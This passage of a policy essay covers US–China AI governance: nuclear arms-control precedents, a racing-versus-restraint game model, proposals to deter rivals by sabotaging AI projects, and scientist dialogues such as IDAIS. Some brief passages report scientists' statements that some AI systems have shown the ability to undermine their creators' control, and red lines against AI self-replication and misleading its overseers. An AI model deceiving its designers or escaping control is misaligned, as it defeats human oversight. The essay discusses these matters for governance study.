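| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer counts nuclear governance as a partial success. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. The Internet developed with little regulation. The US government paid for much of the early research, then left the standards to engineers and private groups.

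He cites US export controls on encryption as a warning. For two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and products weakened to meet the rules left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. The National Academies criticized the restrictions in a 1996 report, and the government lifted most of them within a few years.

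Leading scientists voluntarily stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. This is an encouraging but incomplete precedent for cooperation without a prior catastrophe, because the Soviet state was then starting a secret programme to make biological weapons with the same techniques.

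Vermeer thinks elements of the nuclear model may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that governments can monitor and control. Governments would also have to agree on which risks to prevent, and he doubts they will agree on speculative or vague ones. If all these conditions hold, something like an "IAEA for AI" could help, as long as it guaranteed other countries the benefits of AI without their having to build their own. If AI turns out to be dangerous but easy to build, he considers genetic engineering the better guide. If it poses little danger, he prefers the approach taken to the Internet.

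AI in 2026 fits more than one of these descriptions. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so it resembles the nuclear case. Altering an open-weight model takes far fewer, and an attempt to stop such a model from spreading could fail, as the encryption controls did. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better guide to training frontier models than to AI as a whole, and only while that training stays expensive.

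### China's record in nuclear arms control

Besides the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, the United States now faces a different rival. China was not a party to most of the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made. In 1963, before China had tested a bomb, the two superpowers and Britain tried to bring it into the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but it refused. After its first test in 1964, China called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as Yanliang Pan recounts in *The Foreign Service Journal*.

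Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, explains this attitude in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). American and Soviet arms control grew out of each side's fear that the other was about to strike first. China had far fewer weapons and had faced nuclear threats from both superpowers. Its leaders saw a test ban as a rule the strong had written after finishing their own tests. China did sign the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which came after 1,050 American tests and 45 Chinese ones. Secrecy also made sense as a way to protect a small arsenal, so China has been wary even of measures that limit no weapons, such as talks on reducing nuclear risks.

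But China's position has changed. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. Pan attributes much of the change to American persuasion and help. Chinese leaders wanted American reactors, and Washington made non-proliferation commitments a condition of selling them. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) rejects the claim that China is "just not interested" in arms control, citing some progress during the Obama years.

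China has been less willing to accept limits on its own arsenal, which more than doubled between 2015 and 2025 by the estimates Wu gives. In November 2025, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeated the government's position that the countries with the largest arsenals must make drastic cuts. It also argued that openness about intentions matters most, and gave China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. American negotiators have usually wanted openness about numbers and sites, which outsiders can check.

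Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended the talks in 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and the two governments have not held any since, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). There are faint signs of improvement. Washington has been pressing for each country to visit some of the other's nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. China may still be making that demand in private, since Trump told Fox News the same day that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

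### Two entangled economies

Americans and Soviets barely traded with each other. Their trade was worth about $4.5 billion in 1979, near its Cold War peak. American trade in goods with China was about $580 billion in 2024, roughly thirty times as much after adjusting for inflation.

Trade gives each government ways to reward and punish the other that Washington and Moscow mostly lacked, and the reactor sales show that this can work. But trade also gives each government more to fear from the other. In 2018 the United States sharply restricted nuclear exports to China over worries about theft and military use. Pan adds that China built its export-control system in the 1990s under American pressure and with American help, and now uses it to threaten to cut American supplies of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. The most important bottleneck in AI is in Taiwan, which Beijing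 claims and which is the most likely cause of a war between the two countries.

In one respect, the AI rivalry is more like the Cold War than today's nuclear rivalry is, because a deal on frontier AI would need only two leading countries. Perry World House doubts that the old model of superpower arms control can work for three nuclear powers of comparable weight.

China saw the 1963 test ban treaty as a rule that kept the leaders ahead, and it would probably see a cap on AI the same way if the cap took effect while American companies led. It should find measures that don't freeze anyone's position easier to accept. China has often resisted even such measures for nuclear weapons, but it agreed to a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, so its nuclear record may understate its willingness to cooperate on AI.

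## When rivals gain from restraint

The United States and China will each hold back on AI only if they expect to benefit. Much of the theory about when rivals benefit from restraint comes from people who studied nuclear weapons.

### Schelling and the security dilemma

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that few conflicts are pure contests in which one side loses whatever the other gains. A measure that makes war less likely can therefore be worth having even if it also helps the enemy. Schelling and Halperin made their case for bargaining between enemies the following year.

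A shared interest doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he expects the burglar to shoot, and the burglar, expecting this, might shoot first.

Countries face a slower version of this problem, called the security dilemma. A country that arms to protect itself makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too, and both may end up worse off. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

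It is hard to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An outsider who sees a new data centre can't tell whether it will be used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks. Private ownership may not reassure a rival either. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with those of the United States more broadly.

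Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could locate the submarines and mobile missiles a country needs to retaliate after a surprise attack. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks defenders could prevent this with decoys and other countermeasures. But leaders who wrongly fear a disarming strike could still start a war.

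Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. But their evidence is mostly China's public behaviour, some of which supports the opposite view. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

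### A model with two countries

A small model with invented numbers shows how the choice between racing and restraint depends on the danger. Suppose two countries each decide once whether to race towards more powerful AI. Each country that races adds a probability q of a catastrophe in which each country loses C. A country that races alone gains W, and the country it leaves behind loses L. If both race, neither gets ahead, and only the added danger remains.

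The table gives one country's expected result when C is 100, W is 5 and L is 20. Coming second is then four times as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is five times as bad as coming second.

| What the two countries do | Formula | q = 3% | q = 10% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival restrains | W − qC | 2 | −5 | −20 |
| It restrains, its rival races | −L − qC | −23 | −30 | −45 |
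| Both race | −2qC | −6 | −20 | −50 |

If its rival shows restraint, a country gets W − qC from racing and 0 from restraint, so racing is the better choice when qC is less than W. If its rival races, the country gets −2qC from racing and −L − qC from restraint, so racing is the better choice when qC is less than L.

When qC is below both W and L, a country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 3%, it gains 2 by racing alone, and if its rival races, it loses 6 by racing too, instead of 23 by restraining itself. The result is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and lose 6 each, although both would do better if neither raced.

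When qC lies between W and L, a country's best choice depends on what its rival does. If q is 10%, a country that races alone loses 5, so it should show restraint if it is sure its rival will. But if the rival races, the country loses 30 by showing restraint and only 20 by racing. A mutual race and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one results depends on how much the countries trust each other.

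When qC is above both W and L, restraint is always the better choice. At 25%, even a country whose rival is already racing loses less by staying out (45) than by joining in (50), so it would hold back without any agreement.

With these numbers, the boundaries between the cases lie at 5% and 20%. The 20% boundary assumes that the two countries' risks simply add up. If their accidents were independent, a second racer would add slightly less danger, and the threshold above which restraint is always the better choice would rise to about 28%. The countries in the 25% example would then still need to trust each other.

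At 10%, a country should restrain only if it believes its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Let p be the country's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain. Restraint then has an expected result of −30(1 − p), and racing has one of −5p − 20(1 − p). The two are equal when 5p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. In general, the required probability is (L − qC) / (L − W).

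### What evidence and verification can change

Evidence that AI is dangerous reduces how much a country must trust its rival before choosing restraint. If a country raises its estimate of q from 6% to 15%, it needs to be only 33% sure that its rival will hold back, down from 93%. Better evidence could therefore make restraint possible even if the two governments trust each other no more than before.

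But both governments have to believe the evidence. Suppose the United States puts q at 10% and China puts it at 3%. China will race whatever the United States does. If American leaders know this, they will race too, because by their own estimate they would lose 30 by restraining alone and 20 by racing. A warning that only one government believes won't change the outcome here unless it raises that government's estimate above 20%.

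Reducing the loss from coming second also lowers the trust needed. If L were 12 instead of 20, the trust needed at 10% would fall from 67% to 29%. A promise to share the benefits of AI might reduce this loss, if the country that expected to come second believed it.

Verification helps most in the middle range. At 10%, a country that could see its rival holding back would want to hold back too, so inspection alone might be enough. At 3%, a country gains 2 by cheating on a rival it knows is holding back, so the penalty for getting caught would have to be larger than 2. At 25%, neither country wants to race and there is little to inspect.

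Inspection also has to be quick. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint works only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. If a violator could build a decisive lead in three months, an inspection that took six would come too late.

### Surprises from other race models

The two-country model leaves out repeated choices, third competitors, and the private companies that stand between a government and its AI. Other models include some of these factors, and a few of their results are counterintuitive.

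Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also varies the teams' "enmity" between runs, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

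In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between teams always increases the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities increases it too. For two teams with the maximum enmity, and capability varying over a range twice as wide as safety, the risk is zero if neither team knows how capable anyone is, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability gains little on average by cutting safety, whereas one that sees a rival just behind it has a strong reason to. When both capabilities are known, halving the enmity cuts the risk to 23%. Having five teams instead of two, with all capabilities known, raises it to 67%.

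This result concerns information about who is ahead in a race that nobody has agreed to stop, so it isn't necessarily an argument against letting rivals inspect each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because the two firms in its model can watch each other and respond. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms can race or "pace", which means keeping AI at a level that safety research can handle. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

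Fudenberg and Koh find the same three cases as the small model. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk racing and pacing both are, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. They wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. When decisions are repeated, a firm may pace today because it fears that cheating would set off a race tomorrow. But if the risk is low enough and firms care little enough about the distant future, this threat fails and they race forever.

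Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can reduce risk less than expected or even increase it, because the rivals become more willing to use them. In the small model, both countries hold back when q is 25%, so there is no risk. If a breakthrough cuts q to 10% and the two distrust each other, both race, and the total risk rises to 20%.

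Safety research can still be worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety favours pacing, since a firm that waits for safety to catch up has less time to wait. Steady progress that shortens the wait has a different effect from a one-off improvement that makes racing look tolerable.

Models differ on whether an even race is the most dangerous kind. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest when two countries are nearly level, but they also find a situation in which the leader pauses and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind, but not hopelessly, will cut corners on safety if it is hostile enough, and in that case the danger falls when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the one experiment with people, reached a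 similar conclusion. Volunteers playing a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result is a reason to worry about a country that has fallen behind as well as about a close race.

If the United States and China restrained their AI development while a third country outside the talks raced ahead, both would bear the risk of its accidents and could fall behind it. No other country looks close to posing this problem in 2026, but an agreement meant to last many years would have to allow for it.

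### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Threatening the racer is a more forceful way to discourage racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country that builds superintelligence will either control it, which endangers its rivals, or lose control of it, which endangers everyone. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases, with anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If every country expects sabotage, none should dare to try for dominance.

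Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already describes the AI superpowers' position. To keep that position stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to give rivals some view of what happens inside the centres.

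In the small model, a credible threat of sabotage lowers both W and L, because a country can't count on keeping a lead and its rival need not accept being left behind. Suppose it halves them, to 2.5 and 10. At a q of 3%, a country racing alone would then lose 0.5 instead of gaining 2, so mutual restraint would become possible. But each country would still have to be 93% sure that the other would hold back, and this calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war.

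In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that once AI does AI research without human help, a short lead could grow into an overwhelming one. This is speculative, but they point out that most frontier companies plan to automate research in this way.

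*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the scheme assumes rivals can observe AI progress and stop it before it produces something smarter than people. David Abecassis of MIRI, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, fears that self-improving AI could reach that point in days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months to years, and that greater openness would let governments set earlier limits if necessary.

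Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a country loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined country would still have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. They have a better answer to the complaint that victims of a cyberattack often can't tell who did it. Sabotage works by stopping the project, so the victim doesn't need to identify the attacker, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing the right enemy.

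Their reply about escalation is less convincing. Critics warn that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. That may be so, but a policy of threatening attacks gives governments more occasions to make that mistake. Their example is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over data centres that look harmless, unless the other side's AI was plainly about to give it a decisive advantage. Washington considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

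### The American lead

How much either country would gain by racing in 2026 depends on how far apart they are. Chris McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is eight months behind the US. He worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He also estimates that models double in capability every four months, so an eight-month lead would be two doublings.

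Any single figure for the American lead is rough, because companies keep some of their best models private and a country can be close behind in model quality but far behind in the computing power to run those models. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in the year he was writing. He thinks tighter export controls could extend the lead to between 18 and 24 months.

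Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that the American lead made talks with China possible. McGuire also thinks a lead gives Washington leverage, but he considers the present one too small. He thinks Beijing mainly fears falling further behind, not a terrorist misusing a model. He cites the official AI talks in 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He therefore recommends "maximum pressure" now, so that China comes to see limits on American AI as in its own interest.

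China's complaints in 2024 are good evidence that it cares about chips, but weaker evidence that it doesn't care about safety, since a government can want both. If McGuire is right, L is larger than qC for the Chinese government. Widening the gap would make L larger still, which seems to give China more reason to race.

His strategy makes sense only if the lead becomes so wide that China gives up on closing it. Racing would then no longer save China from coming second, and its best option would be a deal that slowed the United States. But the United States would have less reason to accept one, because it would be giving up a lead that looked safe. And before the gap became hopeless, China would for a time be a capable and frustrated laggard, a position that *Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies as dangerous.

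The Cold War supports both sides of this argument. In 1963 the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two still agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. But they did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A large lead in AI may therefore not prevent the United States and China from setting up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, but it could seriously hinder an agreement to limit AI itself.

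### The company slowdowns of September 2026

Companies, as well as governments, help decide how fast AI advances. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown and called for "pacing the frontier", slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also scaled back his company's development that month. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing as well. Critics objected that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

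Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", as ABC News reported. Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Amodei's worry matches the middle case of the small model, where restraint is wise for a country only if its rival restrains itself too. Altman's sentence covers only American competitors and leaves open what he would do if a Chinese company were about to overtake his.

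Trump thought restraint would be a mistake. He told reporters the same month that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow down. In the model, this amounts to believing that W and L are large and q is small.

Voluntary slowdowns by individual companies may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each puts into making AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The racing figures are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.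 The more useful result is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A binding speed limit for American companies would remove the pressure they put on each other, but it would not address Amodei's worry that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists ask Washington to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

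## Contact between scientists across the divide

A warning about AI makes restraint easier only if both governments believe it, and each may distrust a warning from its rival. Scientists who know each other can sometimes overcome this distrust. When this works, experts from the two countries agree on a technical fact that matters for policy, some of them take it to leaders who trust them, and the leaders act on it.

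Any of these steps can fail. The political scientist Peter Haas, who called such groups "epistemic communities", thought they had the most influence when policymakers were unsure enough to want advice and the experts had standing inside government. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024), in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, add that trust between the experts also mattered in the Cold War. Soviet scientists were more willing to argue for an American idea in Moscow if they believed the Americans were arguing for it in Washington.

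### Pugwash and Dartmouth

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. They shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits them with influencing the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

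During the test ban negotiations, a proposal by American and Soviet scientists reached Khrushchev but made no difference to the final treaty. Washington and Moscow had discussed banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. At the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, the scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors inside the Soviet Union without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered to host three that December. But the Americans also wanted more on-site inspections than he would accept, and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

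Private American and Soviet citizens also met at the Dartmouth Conference, which began in 1960. At a session during the Cuban missile crisis, a participant suggested that the United States offer to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Phil Stewart, who later ran the conference, told Witherspoon and colleagues that the idea reached Kennedy's office through the Vatican and served as a "nudge". Kennedy's advisers were already discussing those missiles, so he may not have needed the suggestion.

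### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

There is better evidence that scientists influenced the ABM Treaty. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not stop a determined attacker and would speed up the arms race. An attacker who wants 200 warheads to get through needs 400 if the defence stops half of them, and will probably build more in case the defence is better than it looks. The Americans therefore proposed a treaty to limit defences.

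Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took up the argument in Moscow. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who later worked closely with Soviet scientists, writes in *Arms Control Physics* that they helped persuade their government to accept it.

Persuading the Soviet leadership to limit missile defence took years. When President Johnson and his defence secretary made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, he rejected it. A month later Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defence, but did not persuade them. Moscow agreed to negotiate in 1968, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Andrei Kokoshin, later a Russian deputy defence minister, recalled that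 the Americans had begun with more ideas about arms control and "we borrowed some of them".

Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. The United States announced its own missile defence in September 1967, which threatened the Soviet Union with an expensive race against a richer country. The defence the Soviets were building around Moscow could stop only a few missiles. The American programme also came within one vote of defeat in the Senate in 1969.

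Soviet leaders might therefore have wanted a deal even without Artsimovich. But they first had to believe that limiting defences was in their interest and not an American trick, and scientists they trusted had been telling them it was. Most of the evidence for this influence comes from participants' recollections, which are enough to conclude that the scientists contributed, but not to judge how much.

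### Velikhov's committee and the Soviet test site

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a missile defence based partly in space, which critics called Star Wars. In response, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists. He wanted to repeat the conversations of the 1960s with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would persuade Washington, through their American colleagues, that such a system was a mistake. The committee published a letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel then chaired, replied that it had not, and the two groups began visiting each other.

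Von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible", but it had more success in the Soviet Union. Its members calculated that cheap countermeasures could defeat a space-based defence, and Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would rely on these instead of building its own defence. But Soviet experts may not have needed American help to reach this conclusion. Around 1980 Velikhov had taken part in a review that rejected a Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors as too costly and vulnerable, according to von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*.

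The committee's work on nuclear testing depended much more on foreigners. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's government declined, arguing among other things that nobody could verify a halt. Seismometers near the test sites could help verify one, especially if they recorded high-frequency vibrations, which make it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

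Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed putting private monitoring stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry turned him down, so he tried the Academy of Sciences. In May 1986 Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, discussed the project, some members strongly opposed letting Americans in before Soviet scientists could visit Nevada. But the NRDC had moved so fast that they could not easily stop the project.

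The House of Representatives voted that August to suspend American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet halt continued. Supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*). The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the monitoring can't have been the only cause.

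Von Hippel thinks the project mattered more because it showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil, a year before the INF Treaty required it. But Gorbachev's government was opening up in other ways at the same time, and in September 1986 its diplomats accepted inspections of military exercises. The congressional vote is on the public record, but what we know of the Politburo meeting depends on Velikhov's own account.

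Velikhov's greatest asset was his access to Gorbachev, whom he had accompanied to Britain in December 1984. Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race, and a different Soviet leader would probably not have let the seismometers in from California.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Gardels compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, convened the first IDAIS meeting in 2023. The table is based on accounts by IDAIS and Tsinghua University.

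| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests | Officials present or briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated safety research and governance | None named |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Red lines, with registration of advanced models | Senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe before the world is ready | Emergency plans, proof of safety, research on verification | Policymakers, and former Irish president Mary Robinson |
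| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Safety checks by developers, red lines that others can verify | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by terrorists, criminals and individuals | Testing before release, access controls, sharing of threat information | None named |

The Beijing signatories listed five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line was that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other four. The list was easier to sign because it used vague words such as "unduly" and "substantially", which would also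 make it harder to enforce.

In Venice the scientists tried to make the red lines more practical. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a "safety case", an analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. National authorities would also agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies. The signatories wanted governments to cooperate on safety research and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

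The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The London signatories narrowed the subject to attacks carried out without a government's approval. They warned that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked for thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, set by a "legal compact" and not just by voluntary promises, according to the text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Delay matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The two governments should find this agenda easier than the Beijing one, since it gives them a common enemy and doesn't require either to distrust its own AI.

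The scientists have had better access to leaders in China than in the United States. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries mention safety but not the specific risks discussed, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). IDAIS names no serving American official who received any of its first four statements. In the Cold War cases, scientists on both sides lobbied their own governments, but there is little public sign that IDAIS has done this in Washington.

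### Other unofficial talks on AI

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on military AI since 2019. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva, as the *Financial Times* later reported. In July 2025 a workshop in Shanghai covered early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its hosts included two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford researchers and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety.

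Chinese institutions host many of these meetings, supply experts and pass the results to officials. Most of these institutions have ties to the state. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. The academy also promotes voluntary safety commitments that 22 Chinese companies had signed by July 2025. In February 2025 several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' government safety institutes. An official of China's state planning agency later confirmed that the association had government support.

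Unofficial talks can also stop abruptly. American and Chinese experts and officers met 22 times between 2004 and 2019 to discuss nuclear weapons, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. A Pentagon agency paid about $5 million for the talks, then withdrew because China would not move to official talks and was sending more junior officers. A Chinese participant cited visa trouble and harassment at American airports. By contrast, the Dartmouth Conference got its American funding from private foundations and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A non-profit organises IDAIS, which gives it some of the same protection against a government withdrawing support, although its participants still need visas.

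### Whether any official act resulted

The clearest signs of influence are in companies and laboratories. Two months after Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the Beijing red lines, his company and 15 others promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. At the same summit, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, urged governments to agree on red lines. In July 2025 his organisation and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 models against it. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, so the similar wording is probably not a coincidence.

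Government actions are harder to trace to contact between scientists. The Venice signatories urged states to fund AI safety institutes, and China's safety association appeared five months later. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how leading Chinese AI thinkers built it, and Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed in Venice, spoke at its first major event. But Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in 2023, and China needed a body that could deal with them, so it would probably have created one anyway.

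The Venice signatories also wanted states to report AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the channel Washington and Beijing agreed on two years later would be used to report incidents that threaten national security. But the channel came out of the trade talks, and the Cold War hotline was an obvious model. Officials can also favour talks for reasons unrelated to scientific agreement. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that talking would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

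Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject private experts from both countries had discussed. But the United States had already adopted this rule in 2022.

No public evidence clearly connects these meetings to any official American or Chinese action on AI. That doesn't show the meetings have failed, since IDAIS is only three years old and the ABM Treaty came eight years after the talks of 1964. A bigger concern is that IDAIS has mostly produced statements. Von Hippel and colleagues concluded from their own experience that demonstrations and visits to important sites attract much more attention from governments than papers do.

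### Company scientists, state ties and disagreement

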